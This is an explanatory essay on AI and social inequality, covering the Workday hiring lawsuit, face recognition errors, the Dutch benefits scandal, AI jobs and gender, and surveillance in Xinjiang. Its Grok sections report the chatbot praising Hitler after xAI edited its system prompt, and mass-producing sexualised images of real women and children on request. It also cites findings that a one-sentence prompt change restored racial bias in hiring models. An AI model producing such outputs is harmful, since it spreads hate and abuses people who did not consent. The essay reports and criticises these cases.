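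On 22 June 2026, Lin allowed claims under California's discrimination law, even for people living elsewhere, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from California, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. She dismissed one plaintiff's new claim of bias against Asian Americans, and a theory based on Workday's hiring of its own staff, because the court had not given permission to add them. She also allowed a disability claim by a plaintiff who, HR Dive reports, has asthma and has survived cancer. That plaintiff alleges that the tools can infer illness from signs such as medical leave. Workday told HR Dive that the claims are false, that its customers control their own hiring and that its tools look only at job qualifications. In July, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, Lin refused to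 let Workday immediately appeal a ruling on the age claims.

None of these rulings decided whether the software discriminates. In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked the court to certify the case as a class action, alleging harm to Black applicants, women, people over 40 and disabled people. They say Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing workforces, which Workday disputes. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the company's reply of 10 November. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, and Workday argues that for most of them there is no evidence its AI ever scored them. Its lawyers add that the plaintiffs' expert declined to give an opinion on causation, and did not analyse age because the data the parties had exchanged did not include it.

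Workday's most interesting argument crudely compares hiring with and without AI. Applicants described the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not. This weakens the inference that the AI was responsible for an applicant's rejection. But almost every applicant gets mostly rejections and silence, so applicants could report the same outcomes from both groups of employers even if the groups rejected Black applicants at quite different rates. A proper test would compare those rates among similarly qualified people, before and after each employer turned the feature on. The court will hear both sides on 9 March 2027.

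The 2026 hiring audits can't settle the case because they mostly tested general-purpose chatbots for disparate treatment, while the plaintiffs allege that specialised matching tools caused a disparate impact.

### Errors in face recognition

A face recognition system gives each pair of photographs a similarity score and declares a match if the score passes a cut-off. Verification compares a face with one photograph, as a phone does before it unlocks, while identification compares it with a whole collection, such as police mugshots. A false negative is a failure to match two photographs of the same person, which might mean the owner of a phone has to type in a passcode. A false positive is a match between photographs of two different people, which can lead to the arrest of the wrong person.

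*Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, made bias in face analysis famous. It tested commercial programs from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ that classified a person's gender from a photograph, rather than programs that recognised individuals. The study used 1,270 pictures of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, grouped by skin tone and gender. The worst program misclassified 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women, while no program misclassified more than 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), the three companies had released new versions, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. The companies had apparently made these improvements within about a year in response to public criticism.

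The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government laboratory that tests facial recognition algorithms, found in 2019 that the accuracy of most of them differed between demographic groups. In one-to-one matching, false positives were often 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, depending on the algorithm. Some algorithms developed in Asia showed no such gap between Asian and white faces, which suggests that training photographs were part of the cause. The rates could still be small. In one NIST example cited in the Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics*, the false match rate was 0.025 per cent for Black men and 0.1 per cent for Black women, the latter ten times the rate for white men. The association represents the industry, but it fairly points out that NIST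 tests whatever developers submit, including weak programs that police are unlikely to buy.

Accuracy has improved much since then. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, written in 2026, puts the error rate at about one in 1,000, depending on conditions, and reports that errors have roughly halved every two years in some evaluations. It also finds that systems still do worse on women than on men and worse on Black people than on white people. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* shows how to measure the remaining gap. For each algorithm, testers set the cut-off for a match so that 3 in every 100,000 comparisons of different people give a false match. They then calculate the rate for each combination of sex, age group and region of birth, and divide the highest rate by the lowest. The test pictures are good frontal portraits,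 so poor lighting can't explain a gap in false matches.

Small differences grow when police search a large collection. If each comparison has a false match rate f, and errors are independent, the chance of at least one false match among N photographs is

1 − (1 − f)^N.

Suppose a collection holds 10,000 photographs of people from the suspect's demographic group, but none of the suspect. If the false match rate for a single comparison is 1 in 100,000, the chance of at least one false match is about 10 per cent. If the rate is 1 in 10,000, the chance is about 63 per cent. These figures are only a rough guide because, as NIST points out, not every search program makes separate comparisons. Police images are also much lower in quality than the portraits in the test. A police force may not have the latest software either, which is why NIST's Patrick Grother lists the use of old algorithms as a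 risk in his slides, even after years of large gains in accuracy.

### Wrongful arrests

By March 2026, the Federation of American Scientists had counted at least nine documented wrongful arrests, mostly of Black people, in the United States after mistaken face matches. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail for an assault someone else committed, after software flagged him as a possible match for a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face. Police held Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for 11 hours over a carjacking, although the suspect in the surveillance footage was not pregnant. A white grandmother from Tennessee spent nearly six months in jail for a bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited, and lost her home because she couldn't pay her bills.

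The ACLU of Georgia, a civil liberties group, counts at least fourteen people wrongfully arrested after face recognition errors. Nobody knows the real number because disclosure requirements are limited, as the OECD's *AI Facial Recognition Error Leads to Wrongful Arrests in the US* (2025) notes. A defendant might plead guilty without learning that software had suggested their name. It is also hard to calculate a rate of wrongful arrest from the known cases. New York's police made 2,878 arrests after face recognition searches in their first five years of using the technology, but nobody has established how many were mistaken. The racial pattern in the fourteen cases is alarming, though it reflects both software errors and police decisions about whom to search for and whose photographs to keep.

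Human witnesses make the same kind of mistake. Christian Meissner and John Brigham pooled dozens of experiments in *Thirty Years of Investigating the Own-Race Bias in Memory for Faces* (2001) and found that people were about one and a half times as likely to wrongly "recognise" a stranger of another race as one of their own. So police could also arrest the wrong person without software. But a search of thousands of photographs brings in people whose only connection to the crime is that they look like the suspect. A witness shown one of these pictures may well agree with the match, and detectives may then treat one mistake as two independent pieces of evidence.

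From 2012 to 2020, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to spot suspected shoplifters, mostly in neighbourhoods where few white people lived. Because of false matches, staff confronted customers and searched an 11-year-old girl. The US Federal Trade Commission banned the company from using the technology in its stores for five years, noting that false positive rates were higher in stores serving mostly Black and Asian communities. It blamed poor photographs and poorly trained staff as well as the software. Rite Aid's choice of stores also added to the errors, because even a system with equal error rates would have wrongly accused more Black customers if more of the cameras were where they shopped.

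### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The largest of these disasters happened in the Netherlands, where for years the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of cheating on childcare benefits. Under its all-or-nothing approach, parents could have to repay a whole year's benefit, often tens of thousands of euros, over a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. Families lost their homes, and marriages ended. A parliamentary inquiry called its 2020 report *Unprecedented Injustice*, and the government resigned in January 2021.

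Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how, from 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a model that learned from past correct and incorrect claims to give each application a risk score. One input was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, so not being Dutch could raise the score. An official checked the applications with the highest scores without being told why the model had picked them. The Dutch data protection authority ruled this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory, and in 2021 it fined the tax authority €2.75 million for this and related breaches.

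The evidence of discrimination is therefore much firmer than in the Workday case. It is less clear how much of the harm the model caused. Officials also searched by nationality themselves when they suspected organised fraud. In one investigation, they stopped payments to more than 200 families, many with a migrant background, because of suspicions about a childminding agency. The punishing repayments came from the authority's interpretation of the law, which the highest administrative court upheld until 2019. Without the model, officials would have needed some other way to choose whom to check, and their conduct elsewhere suggests that nationality might well have played a part.

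The software probably made the discrimination harder to see. A parent could not dispute an undisclosed score, and the official reviewing the file could not explain it. Human review was a weak safeguard here, as it was for the health care program whose scores doctors rarely corrected. Roy and colleagues cite an experiment in which biased recommendations from language models changed the decisions of people reviewing résumés.

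### Summaries of care records

In England, social workers have begun using language models to summarise notes about the people they support. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Sam Rickman (2025) tested whether such summaries describe women and men differently. Rickman took a London council's real notes about 617 older people, made a second version of each with the person's gender swapped, and had several models summarise both, which produced 29,616 pairs of summaries. Both versions of the notes described the same needs, so any consistent difference between the summaries came from how the model handled gender.

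Google's Gemma described men's needs as more serious than women's. Words such as "disabled", "unable" and "complex" appeared more often in its summaries about men. In one pair of summaries, based on notes that differed only in gender, Gemma described the man as an 84-year-old living alone with a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility, and the woman as an 84-year-old living alone who was independent despite her limitations and able to look after her personal care. Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant gender differences.

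Councils allocate care according to need, so a summary that plays down a woman's problems could cost her help. Rickman didn't observe this happening. The notes were real, but no social worker used the summaries to decide anyone's care. It is also unclear which models councils have bought. The study didn't compare the models with social workers, who may also underplay women's needs in their own summaries. Since one of two models from the same period showed no such bias, a council could largely avoid the problem by testing before it buys. Without testing, it could miss the problem entirely, because a social worker reading one fluent summary can't see what the model would have written about a man.

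### What scale adds

A biased hiring model can affect applicants to thousands of companies, rather than to just one as a biased recruiter does. Suppose someone applies to ten employers, each with an 80 per cent chance of rejecting the application. If the decisions are independent, the chance that all ten reject it is about 11 per cent (0.8¹⁰). If all ten use the same model and it gives the same answer every time, the chance is 80 per cent. In both cases, an applicant gets two acceptances on average, but with the shared model one applicant in five gets ten acceptances and the rest get none.

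Rishi Bommasani, Kathleen Creel and colleagues (2022) named this effect outcome homogenisation in *Picking on the Same Person*. For k systems with failure rates f₁ to f_k, they measure it as

H = (share of people whom all k systems fail) / (f₁ × f₂ × … × f_k).

An H of 1 means that the systems fail the same people no more often than independent systems would. In the example, H is 0.8/0.107, or about 7.5. Bommasani and colleagues trained models on American census data and found that sharing training data reliably increased homogenisation. So employers who buy different products can still reject the same people if those products share training data.

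The effect was generally stronger for individuals than for racial groups, and a simple example shows how that can happen. Suppose employers reject 80 per cent of applicants from one group and 84 per cent from another. If ten employers decide independently, about 11 per cent of the first group and 17 per cent of the second are rejected by all ten. If all ten use the same model, those figures rise to 80 and 84 per cent. Far more people in both groups are shut out completely, but the gap between the groups shrinks from nearly 7 points to 4. Homogenisation therefore harms anyone the model rejects, but it does not automatically increase racial inequality.

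Sharing a model does matter for race if the model is more biased than the employers it replaces. Much of the discrimination in Kline and colleagues' experiment came from a minority of companies, so an applicant could avoid it by applying elsewhere. Applicants would lose that option if every company used the same biased model. Creel and Deborah Hellman make a similar moral argument in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), that an arbitrary rule becomes a serious wrong when it shuts the same person out of a whole range of opportunities. An unbiased model used everywhere would reduce discrimination, because it would replace even the most biased recruiters.

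*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023), by Connor Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, examined commercial services for recognising images, speech and text. The services all failed on the same examples more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Improvements to one service seldom fixed the examples that every other service also got wrong. In medical imaging, the paper found racial disparities in the models' shared failures that did not appear in human experts' judgements.

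Human decisions are never fully independent either. Ten recruiters reading the same thin résumé will tend to agree, so the real increase is smaller than the jump from 11 to 80 per cent. Employers can also set up the same product differently. Workday says that two companies built its disputed features using different data, and that each customer chooses whether and how to use them. If so, a rejection by one Workday customer may be a poor guide to how the next one will decide.

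### The case for algorithms

Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein (2018) argue in reply, in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, that discrimination can be easier to prove when an algorithm is involved than when a person decides alone. A manager who rejects a Black applicant can always offer another reason, may sincerely believe it, and can't rerun the decision with the applicant's race changed. An algorithm's designers, however, have to specify what it should predict, which information it may use and which past cases it should learn from. An investigator can examine each of these choices, feed the program altered applications and measure how its output changes.

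Mullainathan co-wrote both the 2004 résumé audit and the study of the health care program that used cost as a measure of need, and compared them in a 2019 *New York Times* essay, *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People*. The résumé audit took months of sending out fictitious applications and could not show which individual employers needed to change or how. To find the bias in the health care program, the researchers needed only a statistical analysis of records, and they then built a less biased version. The Gender Equity Policy Institute cites validation studies of two criminal risk tools in which women were rearrested less often than men with the same score. Similarly, researchers could discover that these tools overrated women's risk because the tools had produced a number for each person, a kind of record that few judges leave.

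Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that this transparency depends on companies keeping their data and giving investigators access to it. Without access, an algorithm can be more opaque than a manager, because rejected applicants may not know it exists. A lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union made this objection in Dastin's report on Amazon. The Workday case is evidence for both views. The plaintiffs have obtained evidence about hundreds of employers through one lawsuit, which would have been almost impossible if each employer's recruiters had made every decision unaided. But after more than three years, the data still doesn't include applicants' ages.

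In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues tested whether an algorithm could also make better decisions than judges. They trained one on New York City bail cases to predict which defendants would fail to return to court. In a simulation, following its predictions could have cut the jail population by up to 41.9 per cent without increasing missed court dates, and also reduced racial disparities. However, real judges might not follow the predictions, and may have legitimate aims that the algorithm ignores. The separate argument over COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, was about what fairness should mean.

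### Field comparisons with human decision-makers

Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel ran the largest experiment on real hiring, reported in *Voice AI in Firms* (2025). A recruitment company was filling customer service jobs in the Philippines, and about 70,000 applicants were randomly assigned to a human interviewer, an AI voice interviewer, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters reviewed the interviews and made every hiring decision, so the experiment isolated the effect of changing the interviewer.

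About 9.7 per cent of the applicants the AI interviewed received an offer, compared with 8.7 per cent of those whom people interviewed, an increase of 12 per cent. The number who started work rose by 18 per cent, and the number still there after a month by 17 per cent. Given the choice, 78 per cent of applicants picked the AI. Among those who answered a survey, about 6 per cent of the applicants interviewed by people reported gender discrimination by the interviewer, compared with 3.3 per cent of those interviewed by the AI.

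Applicants can be wrong about whether an interviewer discriminated, and some may assume that a machine won't. The survey result is therefore weaker evidence than a comparison of how equally qualified men and women fared. The experiment also provides no evidence about race in the United States or Europe, and the AI asked questions but did not choose whom to hire. Still, the experiment undermines the assumption that replacing a person with AI makes hiring worse for applicants.

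In *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?* (2023), Mallory Avery, Andreas Leibbrandt and Joseph Vecci report two experiments that bear more directly on women's chances in technology jobs. When applicants learned that AI would assess them, the gap between men's and women's application completion rates narrowed. In the other experiment, recruiters rated women lower than men when they judged applications unaided, but the gap closed when they also saw the AI's scores. The AI would have had to be substantially biased against women to place fewer of them among the top candidates than the unaided recruiters did.

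Bo Cowgill's *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (2018) tested an algorithm that chose which applicants for software jobs to interview. Candidates whom the algorithm picked but human screeners would have rejected were 14 per cent more likely to pass the interviews and receive an offer than those whom both picked. They also tended to come from less traditional backgrounds, such as less elite colleges. Like Amazon's algorithm, this one had learned from the company's own human decisions. Cowgill argues that human screeners are inconsistent as well as biased, so they occasionally chose good candidates of a kind they usually overlooked, and the algorithm learned from those choices.

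The evidence on lending is less encouraging. Robert Bartlett, Adair Morse and colleagues (2022), in *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era*, found that Black and Latino borrowers paid higher mortgage rates than others who posed the same risk to the lender. Compared with traditional lenders, online lenders that relied on algorithms had smaller gaps on some government-insured loans but about the same gaps on loans backed by the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Gao and colleagues cite another study of credit, in which machine learning predicted defaults more accurately but increased disparities between racial groups, because the groups did not benefit equally from the better predictions.

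The design of a hiring algorithm can determine whether it selects more or fewer minority applicants than human recruiters do. *Hiring as Exploration* (2020), by Danielle Li, Lindsey Raymond and Peter Bergman, used one large company's past applications to compare two algorithms for choosing whom to interview. The first picked the applicants most like previous successes, and would have selected fewer Black and Hispanic applicants than the company's recruiters did. The second was given a bonus for choosing kinds of applicants about whom it had little data. It would have selected more Black and Hispanic applicants than the recruiters did, and the people it chose were still more likely to be hired than those the recruiters chose.

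## Who controls AI, whose work it replaces and whom it is used against

An AI system that treats everyone alike can still make a society less equal. Suppose a company employs 100 clerks, 80 of them women, and buys a program that can do half their work. It then dismisses 50 clerks chosen by fair lottery. On average, 40 women and 10 men lose their jobs, while the savings go to the owners. A paired audit would find no bias in the program. People who worry about domination therefore ask who owns AI and what the owners do with it, as well as whether its outputs are biased.

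### Who builds and finances AI

Women are a minority at every level of the AI industry, and their share is especially low among its executives. Burleigh (2026) reports LinkedIn's 2026 analysis of its members' profiles in *Women only accounted for 26% of hires in jobs with AI skills*. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) covers people who publish or patent AI research. The Computing Research Association (CRA) surveys North American departments that award doctorates in computing. For investors, WLRN's *Female funding sets record nationally, but there’s more to this story* (2026) uses figures from PitchBook, which tracks private investment.

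| Group | Women's share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| People hired into AI jobs, United States, 2025 | 26% | Burleigh |
| "Members of technical staff" hired, United States, 2025 | 18% | Burleigh |
| Technology executives at AI companies, 27 countries | 13% | Burleigh |
| AI authors and inventors, United States, 2025 | 27.7% | Stanford HAI |
| New doctorates in computer science, North America, 2025 | 23.6% | CRA |
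| Senior investors at larger American venture capital firms | 18% | WLRN |

Many AI companies call the people who build their models "members of technical staff". The median advertised pay for that job is $223,000, according to Axios' *Women are missing out on the AI jobs boom* (2026). Data annotators, who label examples for models to learn from, earn about $51,000, and roughly half of them are women. Axios also points out that AI jobs are a small part of the labour market, so this gap can't change women's average pay much. It matters more for who makes decisions.

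Stanford HAI found that the ratio of men to women among AI authors and inventors had stayed flat since 2010 in almost every country it covered, though it did not cover China. Saudi Arabia had one of the highest shares of women, at 32.3 per cent, so this measure is a poor guide to overall gender equality in a country.

The figures on race fit the phrase "white patriarchal dominance" less well. About half of the 2025 doctorates in computer science went to people who were not residents of the country where they studied. Among residents whose race the CRA knew, 57.9 per cent were white, 30.9 per cent Asian, 4.8 per cent Hispanic and 2.6 per cent Black (14 people, three of them women). Black and Hispanic Americans are therefore scarce in the next generation of researchers, but white Americans are not a majority of it.

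Recent figures on the race of investors are harder to find. In a 2020 survey of American venture capital firms, summarised by CPA Practice Advisor, 3 per cent of investment partners were Black and 4 per cent were Hispanic. Deloitte's *VC Human Capital Survey* found "significant but somewhat inconsistent progress" by 2022.

Venture capital is even more concentrated among men than jobs are. In 2025, American companies founded only by women raised $3.2 billion in 794 deals, or 1.1 per cent of all venture capital. Companies founded only by men raised $191.1 billion in 10,048 deals. The average deal was about $4 million for the women and $19 million for the men, though women more often start companies in consumer goods and other fields that need less money than AI does. Companies with at least one female founder raised a record 27.7 per cent of the total, but Fortune (2026) attributes the record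 to two AI companies, Anthropic and Scale AI, and Scale AI's female co-founder had left in 2018.

In the first quarter of 2026, five venture capital firms raised 73.1 per cent of the new money that investors committed, and five companies received $195.6 billion (PitchBook-NVCA, 2026). Hiring more women would not change this concentration, though a more varied staff may notice faults that others miss, as Buolamwini and Gebru, two Black women, did with face analysis software. If a few people control a technology that billions use, the rest of the public has little say in it, whatever the race or sex of those few.

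### How an owner can change a model's answers

The clearest example of an owner using this control is Grok, a chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on his social network, X. During 2025 xAI repeatedly changed Grok's answers by editing its system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each user's message. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) explains that these instructions override the user's. A company can rewrite its system prompt instantly, without retraining the model. Most companies keep theirs secret.

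In February 2025, an edit briefly stopped Grok from naming Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation. xAI blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and reversed the change, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. On 14 May, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa, where Musk grew up, in reply to unrelated questions. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that xAI said someone had changed the prompt without permission. The company then made the prompt public.

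Other changes followed complaints from Musk. When a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, it answered "misinformation and disinformation". WUSF (2025) reports that Musk promised to "fix that by morning", after which the answer became "low fertility rates". Musk also accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" when it answered that right-wing political violence in America was more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence. Grok's answer was correct, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

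In early July, xAI told Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. Within days Grok was calling itself "MechaHitler" and recommending Hitler as the man to deal with "anti-white hate". xAI removed the instruction and deleted many of the posts. On 15 July, it added an instruction to base answers on independent analysis, not on the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI.

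The *New York Times* then measured how far the edits had moved Grok. Its reporters recreated Grok's earlier behaviour by running it with system prompts that xAI had used on different dates, and asked it the same 41 political questions from a survey each time. By 11 July, answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right, but answers to about a third, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, had moved to the left (FlowingData, 2025). A version of Grok for businesses, which runs without these instructions, gave more neutral answers, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*.

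These tests are strong evidence that an owner can change the politics of a widely used model within days. They also show that the control is crude, since xAI presumably did not want Grok to praise Hitler or to move left in a third of its answers.

Later changes have been harder to interpret. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compared conversations about abortion with Grok 3 in February 2026 and Grok 4.3 in July. Grok 3 took a position in at most 8 per cent of its first answers, while Grok 4.3 did so for 34 per cent of users who presented themselves as strongly liberal. Grok was also the only system tested whose answers on gun control mirrored the user's views on abortion. Outsiders can't tell whether xAI intended any of this, and they can no longer test Grok 3.

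People caught the 2025 changes quickly because Grok posts its answers in public. A change to a private hiring tool would attract much less attention, and Karvonen and Marks found that adding one sentence to a prompt could bring back a gap between Black and white candidates. The newest hiring audits had good results, but if post-training removed the old bias in favour of white men, as Gao and colleagues suggest, the improvement depends on companies continuing to want it. Control over a model's behaviour would be even more dangerous if governments came to rely on a few companies' models, since it might then help someone seize power.

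### Which jobs are exposed

Most people will never be members of technical staff, but many do work that AI can now do. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, published its latest estimates in March 2026, using data from 84 countries and an exposure index. OHS Reps' *ILO Report* explains that the index rates how far generative AI could affect each occupation and the tasks within it. Exposure is high for a payroll clerk, who spends much of the day entering and checking figures, and low for a bricklayer.

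According to People Matters, the researchers then classed 82 of 436 occupations as female-dominated, 89 as male-dominated and the rest as mixed. Generative AI could affect 29 per cent of the female-dominated occupations and 16 per cent of the male-dominated ones. In the highest categories of exposure, the figures were 16 and 3 per cent. The main reason for the gap is that women do most clerical work, while men do most construction and manual work.

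These percentages are shares of occupations, so a job that employs millions of people has the same weight as one that employs a few thousand. UNU's *The AI Gender Trap* gives an earlier ILO estimate that counts workers instead. In high-income countries, 9.6 per cent of women's jobs were in the highest-risk category, nearly three times the share of men's jobs (3.5 per cent).

Many men's jobs are also exposed to AI. WomenTech Network's *Women in AI Statistics 2026* (2026) cites an estimate by the research institute Brookings that 36 per cent of American women and 25 per cent of men work in occupations where generative AI could save at least half the time their tasks take. Exposure is scored by occupation, so a male payroll clerk gets the same score as a female one. Exposure also differs more between rich and poor countries than between the sexes. The ILO puts it at 41 per cent of jobs in high-income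 countries and 11 per cent in low-income ones.

Exposure scores leave out a lot about the worker. Two people with the same job title can face different risks if only one has a permanent contract and time to retrain. In *When AI Met Gender*, Seo and Chung try to include these differences by looking at four levels.

At the level of individual access, women use AI less than men, partly because of unpaid care work and partly because they rate their own skills lower and see more risk in the technology. At the level of the organisation, managers encourage men more than women to use it. Seo and Chung cite an experiment in which British evaluators read identical CVs written with AI. The evaluators were twice as likely to question a woman's competence as a man's, and tended to treat a man's use of AI as initiative.

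At the level of occupations, they argue that employers regard women's work as mere support and are therefore quicker to think a machine can replace it. At the final level, the labour market as a whole, women hold more of the part-time, temporary and low-paid jobs that employers find easiest to cut. A part-time payroll assistant on a fixed-term contract who looks after her children in the evening could be at a disadvantage on all four levels, but an index based only on her occupation would capture just one.

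The framework is useful for deciding what to measure, but some parts of it have much more evidence than others. Surveys can show who uses AI. It is much harder to show that employers automate a job because they undervalue the women who do it, since clerical tasks are also easier to automate than plumbing. Seo and Chung cite the ILO when they write that female-dominated jobs are twice as likely to be "replaced", but the ILO measured exposure to AI. It expects AI to change the quality of jobs more than their number, for example by speeding up work or increasing monitoring.

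### From exposure to lost jobs

The same high exposure score is compatible with several outcomes. An employer might dismiss half the payroll department, keep everyone and process more payrolls, or stop hiring juniors and wait for older staff to retire.

There are signs that employers are choosing the last of these. Seo and Chung cite a Work Foundation survey from August 2026 in which 36 per cent of more than a thousand British employers had cut entry-level jobs. Most of the larger companies gave AI and automation as the cause. That is worrying, but the figure does not separate women from men, and a company cutting costs anyway may prefer to blame AI.

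In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used records from the largest American payroll company. By mid-2025, the number of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by nearly 20 per cent from its peak in late 2022, while employment of older developers had held up. Employment of young customer service workers also fell. One of the clearest early declines was therefore in software development, a well-paid occupation in which most workers are men.

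Official American projections are milder. According to WomenTech Network, the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of customer service representatives to fall by 5.5 per cent between 2024 and 2034 and the number of legal secretaries and administrative assistants to fall by 5.8 per cent, while the number of data scientists grows by 33.5 per cent. If these projections are right, AI would slowly shift work from mostly female jobs to a mostly male one. The shift may be faster than projected because AI has improved so quickly.

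People can also easily blame AI for job losses that have other causes. ESG Dive reports that unemployment among Black women in the United States rose from 5.8 to 6.7 per cent in 2025. They lost jobs in professional and business services, where AI could have contributed, but also in manufacturing, where chatbots are a less likely cause. To show that AI was responsible, researchers would need to compare Black women in jobs exposed to AI with those in jobs that are not, ideally at employers that adopted AI at different times.

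### Who gains from using AI

Exposure to AI can also be an opportunity. If AI could save a secretary half her time, she might do more valuable work, provided she uses it and her employer shares the benefit.

American women are now almost as likely as men to have tried a chatbot. In a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey, reported by WomenTech Network, 47 per cent of women and 50 per cent of men had used one, up from 28 and 39 per cent two years earlier. Men still used chatbots more often, with 27 per cent doing so every day compared with 20 per cent of women.

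The gap between men's and women's use of AI is also larger at work. In a March 2026 survey by the women's organisation Lean In, 33 per cent of men and 27 per cent of women used AI at work daily or constantly. Managers had encouraged 37 per cent of the men and 30 per cent of the women to use it. Women were also more likely to doubt the accuracy of AI's output and to worry that using it might look like cheating. Some of that caution is sensible, and the British CV experiment suggests that the worry about looking bad is also sensible.

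Men do not use AI more than women in every country. DT Next's *Women in India top AI-related skills globally, higher than US* reports that 44 per cent of women and 40 per cent of men in India use AI nearly every day at work. Since the gap reverses in such a large country, it probably has more to do with jobs, training and managers than with any fixed difference between men and women.

Some of the best evidence of gains comes from customer support. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed 5,172 support agents, many of them in the Philippines, as their company introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. Agents resolved 15 per cent more problems an hour on average. The least experienced and least skilled gained most, and the best gained very little, so the assistant narrowed the gap in productivity between them. It also improved the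 English of agents outside the United States. The study was not designed to show whether the agents' pay rose or whether the company later needed fewer of them.

AI can also help people get jobs in the first place, as the AI interviewer did in the Philippine hiring experiment.

### Sexual images made without consent

Some people use AI to hurt women on purpose. In late December 2025, users of X began asking Grok to alter photographs of real women and children, for example by removing their clothes or putting them in bikinis. Interest surged on 31 December, when Elon Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) found in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, about 14 times as many as in the nine days before.

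Two organisations estimated how many of these were sexual. The *New York Times* ran 525,000 of the images through two AI models, one to detect women and one to detect sexual content, and reporters checked a selection by hand. The newspaper concluded that at least 41 per cent of Grok's posts, or 1.8 million, probably contained sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period and judged 65 per cent of them sexualised, which would mean about three million in total.

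The Center also found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample. Scaling up gives

(101 / 20,000) × 4.6 million ≈ 23,000 images of children.

Because 101 is a small number, chance alone could put the true figure anywhere between about 19,000 and 28,000. Sampling error is tiny for the adult images, and the definition matters much more. The Center counted people in underwear or swimwear and, according to Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*, did not assess whether they had consented. Some of the three million images may therefore have been harmless. Even if only a tenth of the lower estimate showed real women who had not consented, that would be 180,000 images in nine days.

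Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States opened investigations, and LexisNexis reports that several countries banned Grok. On 8 January X limited image generation to paying users. The following week it stopped Grok's X account from putting real people in revealing clothing, but users could still make sexual images privately in Grok's app and on its website. Laws against such abuse vary by country.

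Musk's own picture suggests that Grok would undress a man as readily as a woman, so a paired audit might have found nothing wrong with it. Women suffered most of the harm because of what users asked for and because xAI had put the tool on a large social network, where anyone could use it and the results were public.

Rebecca Umbach and colleagues surveyed more than 16,000 adults in ten countries for *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (2024), and 2.2 per cent reported that someone had made or shared synthetic intimate images of them, or had threatened to. The problem seems more common among young Americans. In *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025), the child protection group Thorn found that about one in 17 of those aged 13 to 20 had been a victim. Both surveys took place before Grok made the images so easy to produce, and both miss victims who don't know that an image of them exists.

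The harm may also spread beyond the people in the pictures. The Victorian Women's Trust's *Gender and AI* (2026), an Australian study led by Elise Stephenson, maps 20 gendered harms of AI and argues that they "cascade" from one area of life to another. For example, online abuse can drive women out of public debate, which leaves fewer women in politics to demand action against the abuse. This would help entrench male dominance by weakening the people most likely to object. However, the study only identifies possible connections. It does not measure how many women have left politics because of AI images or how strongly one harm leads to the next.

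### Surveillance of ethnic minorities

Governments also use AI against particular groups, and in the best-documented case neither side is white. Police in Xinjiang, in western China, have used mass surveillance against Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim minorities, in a country where Han Chinese hold most of the power. For *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), Human Rights Watch examined the code of a police app that connected officers to a central database. The system combined information from checkpoints, cameras and home visits, and could flag people for investigation because they used an unusual amount of electricity or often avoided the front door.

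In the *China Cables* (2019), the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published a leaked official bulletin about one week in June 2017. According to the bulletin, Xinjiang's surveillance system had flagged 24,412 people in the south of the region as suspicious, and officials had sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", China's name for the detention camps. Paul Mozur reported in *One Month, 500,000 Face Scans* (2019) that police in Sanmenxia, a city far from Xinjiang, had used face recognition 500,000 times in a month to check whether people were Uyghurs.

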